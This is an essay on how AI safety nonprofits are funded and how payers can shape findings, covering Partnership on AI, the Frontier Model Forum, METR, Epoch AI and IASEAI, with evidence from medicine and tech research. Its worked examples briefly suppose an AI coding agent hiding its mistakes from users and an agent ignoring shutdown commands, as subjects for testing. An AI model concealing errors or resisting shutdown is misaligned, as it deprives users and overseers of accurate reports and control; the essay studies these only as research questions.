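# Research independence in AI safety nonprofits that take money from members and donors

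## Who pays AI safety nonprofits, and what independence from them means

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. Companies that build AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of this work on their own products. Nonprofits do some of the rest, including testing AI models for dangerous abilities, gathering data on the industry, writing guidance for developers and advising governments. They need money for salaries and computing power, and many of those willing to provide it have a stake in the results: the AI companies, their employees, and donors who already hold firm views about how dangerous the technology is.

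Research independence means that researchers choose their questions, methods and conclusions, and decide whether to publish, without the funder's wishes affecting those choices. Nonprofits try to protect it with rules. Some keep fundraisers out of decisions about research. Others pool contributions in a fund that picks the researchers itself, refuse certain donors, insist on the right to publish, or list their funders publicly. Researchers on air pollution, tobacco and medicines faced the same problem of staying independent from funders decades ago, as did company auditors, and much of the evidence on whether the rules work comes from those fields.

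### Four kinds of payer

A member firm is a company that belongs to a nonprofit and pays it a regular fee or contribution. The plainest case is the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded in 2023 for companies that build the most capable AI models. Its members' fees fund it, and their representatives make up its board. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists board members from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and gives operating revenue of $2 million for 2024 and $3 million for 2025. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy such models at scale, so the Forum's funders are, by design, the companies whose products it works on.

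Partnership on AI, a larger body that writes guidance on responsible uses of AI, takes money from member companies and other funders. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft supported it at the start with multi-year grants, and each for-profit "partner" now makes a yearly contribution. Corporate money makes up 53% of revenue and philanthropy 47%, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The same report lists well over a hundred partners, including the ACLU, the BBC, UNICEF and many universities, so most partners do not sell AI, even though companies provide just over half the money.

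Many individuals support AI safety nonprofits as ordinary members, usually paying small sums, while others give amounts comparable to a foundation's. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It lists individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and several named donors among its supporters, but it does not accept money from employees of the leading AI companies.

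Foundations and other grantmakers usually sell no AI, but they have opinions about which risks deserve study, and they can be very large relative to the organisations they support. Epoch AI, which collects data on trends in AI and builds tests of what models can do, publishes its donations with dates and amounts. In Epoch AI's *Funders*, the gifts from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, add up to about $47.8 million between June 2022 and October 2026. Every other gift with a stated amount adds up to about $2.2 million. One foundation thus accounts for roughly 96% of the itemised donations. (The list starts at $70,000 and leaves out Epoch AI's contract income, so the share of total income is lower.)

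A contribution in kind is support in a form other than money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the units in which these companies meter and charge for the use of their models, and an evaluator that runs thousands of tests would otherwise face a large bill. The revenue figure on the standard US tax return for nonprofits, such as Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), leaves out donated services, so a reader who checks only an organisation's income may miss this kind of support.

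Governments also provide funding, though less of it in these cases. METR's funders include the UK's AI Security Institute, and METR gets a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office.

### Members who pay and members who vote

In everyday use, a member is someone who joins and usually pays, but in law a member is someone with certain voting rights. In California, for example, where Partnership on AI has its office, Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5056* defines a member as a person to whom the articles or bylaws give a vote on the election of directors, a merger, a dissolution, or the disposal of substantially all the assets. It also counts anyone whom those documents call a member and who may vote on changes to them, and neither test depends on payment.

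A California nonprofit may still call people members if they have none of these votes, under the rule in Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5332*. Most people who buy an annual museum membership are members only in this everyday sense. A California nonprofit also need not have any legal members, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit* explains, and in that case the directors normally choose their own successors.

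Some dues-paying members can also vote in board elections. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open. Annual dues range from $1,300 for academic bodies and some other nonprofits and public agencies to $70,000 for premier sponsors. A general sponsor with 2,000 or more employees pays $31,500. The advertised benefits of membership include nominating candidates and voting in elections for the OASIS board.

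The difference matters when a member dislikes a study. A company that only pays can complain or stop paying, but one that also votes can help replace the directors, who appoint the chief executive, who decides the research programme. Since a board can usually rewrite the organisation's policies, any rule that protects the researchers lasts only as long as the board is willing to keep it. But members' votes could also shield an organisation from one big donor. If two thousand voting members each paid a little, the donor could withdraw its money but could not remove a director.

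Outsiders can often find out which arrangement a nonprofit has from its US tax return, which is public. The nonprofit must state separately whether it has members, whether members or anyone else can elect or appoint part of its board, and whether any decisions need approval from someone other than the board.

### Charities, business associations and the kinds of gift

Most of these organisations take one of two legal forms, both named after paragraphs of the US tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity in the broad sense. According to the summary in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, its purpose must be religious, educational, charitable, scientific or one of a few others, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. A 501(c)(6) is a business association, or business league. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, it promotes the common business interest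 of its members and must devote itself to improving conditions in one or more lines of business. It may lobby without limit for that purpose. The IRS's *Audit Technique Guide* adds that members must support it with dues at a "meaningful level".

So a business association has to get its support from the industry and serve it. The Frontier Model Forum, a 501(c)(6), describes its work as a public benefit and chooses not to lobby, though its legal form would allow it to. Charitable status doesn't guarantee distance from industry, since Partnership on AI, a 501(c)(3), gets more than half its revenue from companies. Some groups, such as the AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI development, run both a charity and a business association. Organisations can join the Alliance's charity for free, but it expects them to contribute time, talent or assets to its projects. The business association, a 501(c)(6),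 charges dues.

Charity law contains one loose check on dependence. To qualify as publicly supported, a charity normally has to draw at least a third of its support from the public. Gifts from any one private donor count towards that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support over five years. In Partnership on AI's 2024 return, contributions from 2020 to 2024 came to $33.3 million and total support to $35.0 million, which puts the ceiling at about $700,000 per donor. About $15.0 million of the contributions exceeded that ceiling, leaving public support of 52.39%, well above the required third. A charity can therefore pass while large donors supply close to half its contributions, and the calculation is the same whether or not those donors sell AI.

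A second distinction is between a gift and a payment for services. A client who pays for a service can hold the organisation to a contract that specifies a product, a deadline and often a duty of confidentiality. A donor has no such claim, but can choose not to give again. Partnership on AI classes its primary corporate funding as charitable contributions, and expressly not as an exchange for goods or services, to avoid undue influence on its agenda. FAR.AI, a charity that does technical research on making AI systems trustworthy, takes both kinds of money and keeps them separate. Its *We are committed to transparency* sets out a policy of charging for-profit developers market rates where practical, so that donations do not subsidise private companies, and of capping the income from such clients. Epoch AI likewise charges at least as much as industry consultants for its contract work.

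Ordinary association dues do not fit neatly into either category. Members of ASAE, the professional body for people who run associations, cannot deduct their dues as a charitable contribution. They may be able to deduct them as a business expense, except for the 23% that ASAE's *Individual Membership FAQs* attributes to lobbying. When a company says it "supports" an AI nonprofit, the tax treatment is often the quickest way to learn whether it made a gift or bought a membership.

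Gifts are either unrestricted or restricted. An unrestricted gift, also called general operating support, is money the recipient may spend on any of its work. The MacArthur Foundation has made a grant of this kind to Partnership on AI. The recipient may spend a restricted gift only on a purpose the donor has agreed to. Epoch AI has received both kinds. Coefficient Giving gave it $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres and $600,000 in July for computing, then $22.7 million in October for general support. A private donor, Girish Sastry, gave it $100,000 for research on robotics.

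A restricted gift visibly gives the donor a say in the research question. An unrestricted gift lets the organisation choose the question, so nonprofits that care about independence ask for this kind of funding. But an organisation can still depend on a donor whose money is unrestricted. Only about $3.4 million of Coefficient Giving's $47.8 million to Epoch AI was for a named purpose, yet Epoch AI would have to shrink drastically if the foundation stopped funding it.

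The six organisations compare as follows.

| Organisation | Legal form | Main payers | Yearly income, or published grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Companies and foundations, in nearly equal parts | $9.0 million (2024) |
| Frontier Model Forum | Business association, 501(c)(6) | Member firms | $2 million (2024), $3 million (2025) |
| METR | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Individuals, foundations and pooled funds; free tokens from AI companies | $13.6 million (2024) |
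| FAR.AI | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Donors; some paid consulting | No figure on its transparency page, which links its tax returns |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Coefficient Giving; paid work for companies and governments | $22.7 million grant (October 2026) |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Nonprofit | General support from the Future of Life Institute | Grants of $1.85 million (2025) and $1.95 million (2026) |

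A nonprofit's independence also depends on its savings, which can keep it running if it loses a payer. Tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* put METR's net assets at $5.4 million at the end of 2024, against expenses of $8.2 million for the year. Those assets would cover at most about eight months of spending, since not all of them are cash. By the same measure, Partnership on AI had about ten months' worth. ProPublica's yearly figures show that it raised $17.7 million in its first two years and then ran a deficit in each of the next five. Its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million before recovering a little in 2024. I would guess few boards in that position feel free to offend a major contributor, whatever their bylaws provide.

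### An association with thousands of members and one large funder

The membership and funding of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) give different impressions of its independence. The association grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A steering committee under the computer scientist Stuart Russell began work in May 2024, and the association incorporated as a nonprofit that November. CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with IASEAI, says the association has more than 2,000 members worldwide, as well as affiliated organisations from industry, universities and civil society. Thousands of people took part in its first conference, at the OECD's headquarters in Paris in February 2025.

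The association also has a large donor, the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) records a recommended grant of $1.85 million for general support, and its *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records another of $1.95 million for the same purpose. 2,000 members would have to pay $975 each to match the second grant. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so it is one of the donors with strong views.

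The size of IASEAI's membership or Council also doesn't show who controls the association. The bylaws determine who elects the directors, so finding that out requires reading them. The Council develops IASEAI's policies and gives strategic guidance. Helen McElhinney, the director of CDAC Network, was appointed to it, and her committee also includes people from IBM, the AI company Hugging Face and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

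None of this is evidence that the institute steers IASEAI. The association pushes for enforceable rules that go beyond industry self-regulation, and a funder worried about AI would like that programme even if it had no part in writing it. An outsider can't tell whether the money shaped the association's views or was given because of them.

### The five decisions

Research independence covers decisions about the question, staff, method, interpretation and publication. For example, a nonprofit might study whether a company's coding agent hides its mistakes from users. Someone has to choose that question over others, such as whether the agent helps with cyberattacks. Someone also assigns the staff, and a payer who can keep a known critic off the project has influenced the study before testing starts. The method includes which version of the agent to test, how many tasks to use, and how hard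 to push the agent to misbehave. If the agent conceals an error in 4 tasks out of 100, someone has to decide whether to call that rare or alarming. Publication decisions determine who reads the result, how soon, and with which passages removed.

An organisation can keep some of these decisions and share others. At Partnership on AI, directors, half of them from companies, approve the overall research strategy but stay out of the substance of individual projects. Before Epoch AI takes on paid work, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. That independence protects interpretation and publication, but the client has usually helped choose the question. FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights that reveal nothing confidential, but may still be unable to discuss its tests of an unreleased model. All three can fairly call themselves independent,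 though they control different decisions.

METR argues for independence at the earliest of these stages, saying that funding from outside the AI companies has been crucial to pursuing the most promising research directions. That is plausible, but it is METR's own judgement, and a group that has never taken company money cannot show what it would have studied if it had.

The definition concerns payers, but researchers can have other reasons to favour one conclusion. For example, Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. This is a conflict of interest, meaning a stake or tie that could bias judgement whether or not it does, and it would remain even if Epoch AI had no donors.

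Independence is also different from accuracy. An engineer at an AI company can report her employer's test score correctly, and a researcher with no ties to anyone can make a spreadsheet error. The hope is that independent researchers' errors will at least not all favor whoever funds them.

Neutrality means taking no side. Epoch AI, for example, makes no policy recommendations and holds no position on whether AI progress is good. IASEAI campaigns for binding rules, so it isn't neutral, but it could still be fully independent if its researchers decided for themselves that such rules are needed and remained free to publish findings that weaken the case for them.

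Openness means letting others see what was done and who paid for it. The Future of Life Institute lists its grants to IASEAI on its website, with the amounts, but disclosing them does not change how much leverage they give it over IASEAI.

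## How payers can change findings without giving orders

The case for worrying about who pays for research rests on four premises:

1. Payers have a stake in the results.
2. The organisation needs them to pay again.
3. That need changes what its researchers choose to do.
4. Those changed choices change what the public learns.

If all four are true, the public can get a distorted picture of a technology even though no payer gave an order and no researcher lied. The argument also helps explain why nonprofits adopt such different rules. Refusing money from AI companies keeps out payers with a stake in the findings, and savings make the next renewal less urgent. A firewall, which keeps fundraisers out of research decisions, is meant to stop the need for money from influencing researchers.

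A company that pays for work on its own model has the clearest stake in the results. A finding that the model helps users carry out cyberattacks could delay a release or give regulators a reason to act. Employees who own shares have the same interest to a lesser degree. A foundation loses no revenue either way, but its staff may have spent years and large sums on the belief that a certain risk is serious, and may not welcome evidence against it.

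A payer with a stake in a finding may still want it to be accurate. A company that would have to pay for an accident wants to hear about the flaw before the accident happens. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that companies routinely find and fix problems with their products. The asbestos makers and Exxon, which kept quiet about the harms they had found, could not have remedied them and stayed profitable. So payers are most likely to want a wrong result when they can't afford to fix the problem, for example if a whole way of building AI agents is unsafe.

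Organisations differ in how much they depend on any one payer. Epoch AI relies heavily on a single foundation, whereas an organisation with hundreds of equal payers could lose any one of them with little effect. Even then, many payers could leave for the same reason, and this risk is particularly high for an association of member firms. If six AI companies each supply a sixth of the budget, a report that all six dislike puts the whole budget at risk, even though the income looks diversified. But companies fund outside researchers partly because the public trusts them more than it trusts company staff, which gives a well-known evaluator leverage in a negotiation if it threatens to walk away.

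### Instruction and anticipation

The most direct way for a payer to change a finding is to give instructions. The Global Energy Balance Network, an anti-obesity group run by a professor at the University of Colorado, took $1.5 million from Coca-Cola. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) recounts how, according to emails recovered by the Associated Press, the company's chief health and science officer suggested content for the group's website, advised on who should lead it, and edited its mission statement, which mostly blamed obesity on a lack of exercise. The group shut down after the news came out.

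That ending shows why a sensible payer avoids instructions, which leave a record that can destroy the credibility the payer was buying. Surveys also suggest that open suppression is not the usual problem. In *Attitudes and practices of public health academics towards research funding*, almost 20% of the academics surveyed had received money from for-profit organisations. Some had reached results the funder would not have liked, and most of these said the results still came out without delay. The article also cites an earlier survey in which only 33% of academics had the final say over the design of company-funded studies, though they did not report delays or disagreements. Both findings are weak evidence of how often funders interfere, since few people answered the newer survey and those who had given in to a funder had good reason not to answer. But they suggest that a payer is more likely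 to influence a study's design than to block its publication.

In the second route, anticipation, the researcher guesses what the payer would dislike and avoids it, so the payer may never learn that it influenced the work. For example, a director with three months of money left could either test whether a member firm's agent ignores shutdown commands or write a guide to labelling AI-generated images. Both are worth doing, but the guide will offend nobody. She picks the guide and tells herself, perhaps correctly, that more people will use it.

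Recipients sometimes admit that funding influenced their positions. The Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 it sent the state regulator comments that matched the utility's lobbying materials word for word. The conference's director later said it had been clear that "if we wanted the money" the group had to support the utilities' position. A payer can also influence its other grantees by dropping one. The coal company Peabody stopped funding the NAACP's St. Louis branch after the branch criticised fossil fuel interests to the US Environmental Protection Agency, and other grantees could infer that they might lose funding for similar criticism.

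An unrestricted gift can still influence a recipient's findings. Bertrand and colleagues describe a "no-strings attached" $1 million donation from the Coca-Cola Foundation to an association of children's dentists. Around the time of the gift, the association went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". The timing is suspicious, but one case can't show that the money caused the change.

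Anticipation is hard to study because researchers may not notice that they are adjusting their work to suit a funder. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* reports that researchers disagree about whether links with industry skew what universities study, and warns that surveys and interviews can miss outside influences that respondents are unaware of. *The 'snowball effect'*, which concerns scientists who took alcohol-industry money early in their careers, notes that little research exists on how scientists decide whether to seek such funding. Most people who have worked for a grant will recognise the incentive to self-censor, but there is no good estimate of how much research it changes.

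### Selection among honest researchers

The third route is a selection effect, a shift in overall findings that comes from which researchers get funded, though each of them is honest. The four-premise argument therefore understates payers' influence. Even if the need for money never changed any researcher's choices, payers could still change what the public learns by deciding whose work continues.

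*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with a medical disaster. In the late 1970s, many cardiologists thought drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks, but they disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years and cost a lot. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look better. Drug companies chose to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle.

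Funding made these researchers more productive and therefore more influential. They wrote textbooks, organised symposia and sat on advisory panels of the US Food and Drug Administration. Over time, counting heartbeats became the default method, even for scientists with no industry money. When Winkle noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began testing them more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that they had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

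Morganroth held the same views before and after he took industry money, so he could truthfully say that the money had not influenced him. A sceptic might still suspect that the funded researchers were unconsciously biased. To rule this out, Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which the simulated scientists' beliefs are not affected by who pays them.

The model has 20 scientists who choose between giving a drug and withholding it. Withholding is better because it succeeds 50% of the time (p<sub>A</sub> = 0.5), compared with 45% for the drug (p<sub>B</sub> = 0.45). But the scientists use different methods to judge success, so each observes slightly different rates, drawn from a normal distribution around the true values. In every round, each scientist runs between 50 and 100 trials of the option she currently thinks is better, then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, using her own data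 and her neighbours'. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone still in the community. The chance of copying a given scientist equals her share of all the trials, so scientists who run more trials are more likely to be copied.

The model then adds a company, which funds scientist i if her method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin T, that is, if p<sub>B</sub><sup>i</sup> > p<sub>B</sub> + T. Funding lets her run F extra trials a round. Even small amounts of funding made the community markedly less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts lowered the likelihood further. The effect disappeared when all the scientists used the same method, because the company then had nobody to select.

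Holman and Bruner also tested an independent funder as a remedy. Rewarding the most productive scientists made matters worse, because company money had helped some of them become productive. The community did much better when the funder ignored the trials that the company had paid for. A foundation that ranks AI safety groups by their publication record could make the same mistake if companies had paid for part of that record.

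Suppose an AI system has a hazard and 100 honest groups test for it. Fifty use a method that detects the hazard 80% of the time, and the other fifty use one that detects it 40% of the time. After each round of tests, payers renew funding for every group that reported no hazard and for half of those that reported one.

Of the sensitive groups, 80% report the hazard and half of those lose their funding, so 60% survive the round. Of the less sensitive groups, 40% report it, so 80% survive. On average, the numbers change as follows:

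| Rounds completed | Sensitive groups left | Less sensitive groups left | Detection rate among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 60% |
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 57% |
| 2 | 18 | 32 | 54% |
| 3 | 10.8 | 25.6 | 52% |
| 4 | 6.5 | 20.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.9 | 16.4 | 48% |

The last figure is (0.8 × 3.9 + 0.4 × 16.4) / 20.3, or about 48%. Most reports warned of a hazard at the start, but after five rounds most say there is none. The system is as dangerous as before, no group has changed its method, and an inspector who examined any surviving group would find nothing wrong with it.

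The detection rate keeps falling towards 40%, because the ratio of sensitive to less sensitive groups shrinks by a quarter in each round. New groups can halt the decline only if they bring their own methods. If newcomers replace every group that closes and are split evenly between the two methods, the detection rate settles at about 53%. If they learn their methods from the survivors, as in Holman and Bruner's model, the rate still falls towards 40%.

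Payers who prefer alarming results have the opposite effect. Suppose they renew every group that reports a hazard and half of those that don't. The detection rate then rises from 60% to about 71% in five rounds. But if there is no hazard, and the sensitive method gives a false alarm 30% of the time and the other method 10%, the same payers raise the false-alarm rate from 20% to about 24%. Donors who worry about AI could therefore make a field better at finding real dangers but also more likely to report dangers that don't exist.

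All this assumes that payers look at results when they decide whom to fund, and some have. Bertrand and colleagues reproduce parts of a leaked 1994 budget document in which the Mobil Foundation, the charitable arm of an oil company, explained how most of its grants would benefit Mobil. One benefit listed for funding a research station in Bermuda was that a scientist's findings were "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities".

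### Sponsored research in medicine

Medicine has the most data on whether sponsored studies reach different results. The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

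Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). At that ratio, if 50 of 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions.

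The result for harms matters most for a comparison with safety research, but it is almost uninformative. Only four papers addressed it, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is compatible with no difference or with a large one in either direction.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of the usual checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, and somewhat better on blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks could not explain the bias. The choice of comparison may be part of the explanation. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another product of the same company, or a different dose of the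 same drug. Such a trial can be well run and still leave out a competing drug that might have done better. An AI company could similarly pay for a comparison between its new model and its old one.

A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found favourable results in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%), compared with 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). It is weaker evidence than the Cochrane review because this comparison leaves out trials with no industry money, and because favourable results are probably overrepresented among highly cited trials.

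Payers can also influence which questions researchers study, though the evidence for this is less numerical. In 2018, Alice Fabbri and colleagues published a scoping review, which surveys existing studies without combining them into one estimate. Of the 36 articles they found, 19 showed that industry tends to prioritise research on things it can sell, the University of Sydney (2018) reported. This is a count of articles, so it doesn't mean that industry distorts about half of all research. Fabbri and colleagues concluded that corporate interests can pull research away from the questions that matter most for public health, according to Corporations and Health's summary, *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*.

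In another study, Fabbri and colleagues found that 40% of the food industry-sponsored research projects they examined concerned a lack of physical activity, while 10% concerned highly processed food. Exercise does affect health, and all of those projects may have been excellent. *The Science for Profit Model*, an account of how corporations influence science, describes this as research whose focus guarantees a "safe" outcome for industry even if the methods are sound. For an AI company, the equivalent might be research on how users can write clearer instructions rather than on the more awkward question of whether the product should be on sale.

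### What nonprofits say after a company donates

Many AI safety nonprofits advise governments, as do the nonprofits in Bertrand and colleagues' main study. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it must accept and consider comments from the public. Bertrand and colleagues collected the comments that organisations submitted between 2003 and 2016, then used tax records to identify which of the nonprofits had received money from the charitable foundations of large companies.

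A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company had donated to it in that year or the year before. In any given year, only 0.175% of all possible pairs of companies and nonprofits commented on the same rule. The 76% figure comes from comparing each pair with itself at other times, so the lasting interests shared by a drug company and a health charity, for example, can't explain why they comment together more often just after a gift. After also controlling for how active each company and each nonprofit was in a particular year, the increase was 46%. Donations made the year after a comment showed no such association, so the gifts don't look like rewards for comments already sent.

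The comments also became more alike in wording, by about 6% of a standard deviation within the same pair, which is a small and only weakly significant change. Bertrand and colleagues then scored how negative each comment was, to check whether similar wording might hide opposite opinions. They found no sign that it did, but the donations did not bring the scores closer together either.

They also have some evidence on the last premise, that the public or its officials end up with different information. When a nonprofit commented alongside a company that had recently donated to it, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment. In these cases, agencies that usually name commenters also cited the company about 33% more often. These results show that the company got more attention, but not that the rule itself came out differently.

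Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. On the "comments-for-sale" view, nonprofits change what they say in return for money. On the "facilitation" view, companies find nonprofits that happen to agree with them on a current issue and pay for them to be heard, which is another case of selection. Several of their case studies look like sales, but the statistics can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, an official who doesn't know about the gift will mistakenly treat two linked comments as independent.

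Donations seemed to have less effect on whether research-oriented nonprofits commented on regulations, but this result was marginally significant at best. A nonprofit can also change a comment much more quickly than a research programme.

### Studies of technology and AI research

Research on social media is a closer parallel to AI, since some of the same companies own the products and hold the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) give an example of how a study's design can tilt its conclusion. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. One internal Meta study of benefits to users' well-being raised that limit to 10%. Studies of possible harm during the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, used a stricter test that corrects for examining many outcomes at once. One of them found 2.6%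 fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform. The figure to compare with the 5% limit was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so the result did not count as significant. It would have counted under the 10% limit used for benefits. The problem is the easier test for benefits, since correcting for many outcomes is good practice.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. The researchers searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. About 49% of the papers had at least one such author, and most of those papers did not disclose the tie.

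They then sorted the papers into five topics. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on how misinformation spreads, which often studies people who share false headlines. Such papers were scarce in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm from the product itself. Mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis showed no clear pattern either way. The misinformation group was nearly twice as large as the platform group, so a newcomer to the field would read a lot about people who share false headlines.

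The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the companies' support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. We would expect this if the companies picked researchers for their convenient interests, but also if they sought out the best-known scientists. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether the ties changed researchers' interests or the companies picked researchers who already had convenient ones.

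*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using data up to 2022. Companies had funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022. The study used the fields that papers cited to see which subjects they drew on. In company-funded papers, 77% of citations went to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 72% for papers with no declared funding. Company-funded papers leaned more towards linguistics, while publicly funded papers leaned more towards theory.

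These differences are small and may have innocent causes. For example, a company that sells language software has an obvious reason to fund work on language. The data also end before the current generation of AI agents. They rely on the funding that authors acknowledged, so they can miss in-kind contributions.

Neither study compares what funded and unfunded papers conclude about the same question. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call for such comparisons in social media research. For AI safety, a good test would have groups with different payers examine the same model for the same danger, then compare their reports. Until someone does this on a reasonable scale, there will be better evidence that industry ties affect which topics researchers study than that they affect what researchers conclude.

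### Two objections

One objection is that sponsors may pick people who already agree with them. If so, the opinions came before the money, and a link between funding and findings is no evidence that anyone's judgement has suffered.

Holman and Bruner would accept this description of Morganroth, but they answer that it clears the researcher without helping the public, because patients died from a consensus that selective funding had helped to build. The objection does affect which remedies make sense. Guidelines for researchers who take industry money recommend freedom to publish, protection for whistle-blowers and independent oversight. Holman and Bruner argue that even perfect compliance would not prevent selective funding, since the heart researchers had no misconduct to report.

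A stronger version of the objection is that sponsors may be good at choosing what to test. A drug company that pays for a large trial presumably has reason to think the drug works, so its trials could succeed more often without any bias. Similarly, an AI company may be quicker to pay for outside tests of a model it believes is safe. This could explain some of the 1.27 in the Cochrane review. But the review also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Good selection seems less likely to explain that, since picking a good drug should not make the write-up less faithful to the data.

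The other objection is that medicine may not resemble AI safety, and it is right about the size of the effect. A drug trial asks whether a particular product works, and the sponsor nearly always wants the answer to be yes. Payers in AI safety differ in what they want. Some would like reassurance, others expect bad news, and a company may want testers to find a weakness before criminals do. The 27% from drug trials therefore shouldn't be applied to evaluations of AI models.

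Selection by payers could affect findings in AI safety at least as much as in drug trials. Drug trials have established measures, such as how many patients die. Tests for dangerous behaviour in AI leave more to the tester, including how hard to push the model and what to count as a failure, so payers have a wider range of methods to choose from. Far fewer groups also do this work. If only four can test for a certain danger and one of them has the sensitive method, a single decision not to renew that group's funding can remove the method. Companies can also select without spending money, because they decide who gets to test their unreleased models.

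One can't count on payers with opposite preferences to cancel out each other's influence, though they might if they funded work on the same questions. If companies pay for studies of how to make products more reliable and worried donors pay for studies of catastrophe, each set of findings will lean toward its funders' preferences, with little work from the other side to correct it.

Payers can change findings without giving orders if three conditions hold: researchers use different methods, money makes some researchers more influential, and payers favour researchers whose results they like. AI safety very likely meets the first two. The third is hard to check from outside because funders seldom have to explain why they decline to renew a grant, and a stated reason such as "no longer a strategic fit" can cover almost anything.

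## Keeping membership fees apart from research decisions

A firewall is a rule that keeps the people who give or raise money out of decisions about research. How well it protects the research depends on which people and which decisions it covers. Suppose a company pays a nonprofit $500,000 a year, and the nonprofit plans to test whether the company's coding agent hides its mistakes. One of the company's executives sits on the nonprofit's board, the company's engineers have offered to help with the tests, and the nonprofit's fundraiser will soon ask the company to renew. A firewall that covers only the executive leaves the engineers and the fundraiser free to argue for an easier test. If the firewall stops the executive from editing the report but not from voting on the year's research plan, she can still vote to leave the test out.

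Someone who controls the budget, or who hires, pays and dismisses the chief executive, can influence all five decisions, from the choice of question to publication, without ever discussing a study. Complete separation would therefore also keep members, donors and fundraisers out of decisions about the budget and the chief executive. The Frontier Model Forum has no such separation at board level, because its board consists of representatives of its member firms.

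No firewall between fees and research decisions covers a funder's decision to pay again. A company can obey every rule and still stop funding groups whose results it dislikes, which can create a selection effect in favor of groups whose results it likes.

### Partnership on AI's rules

The published rules of Partnership on AI, together with its tax return, give companies the following roles:

| Decision | A company, as payer | A director from a company |
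|---|---|---|
| Admitting a new partner | No vote | Votes |
| Approving the overall research framework | No vote | Votes |
| Setting the chief executive's pay | No vote | Votes |
| Deciding what a project finds or recommends | No vote, but its staff may contribute | Has no say |
| Contributing again next year | Decides alone | Not a board decision |

Only for-profit partners have to pay. The organisation called their payments "membership dues" in its older *Frequently Asked Questions* and now calls them charitable contributions. They are membership fees under either name, because a company must pay them every year to be a partner.

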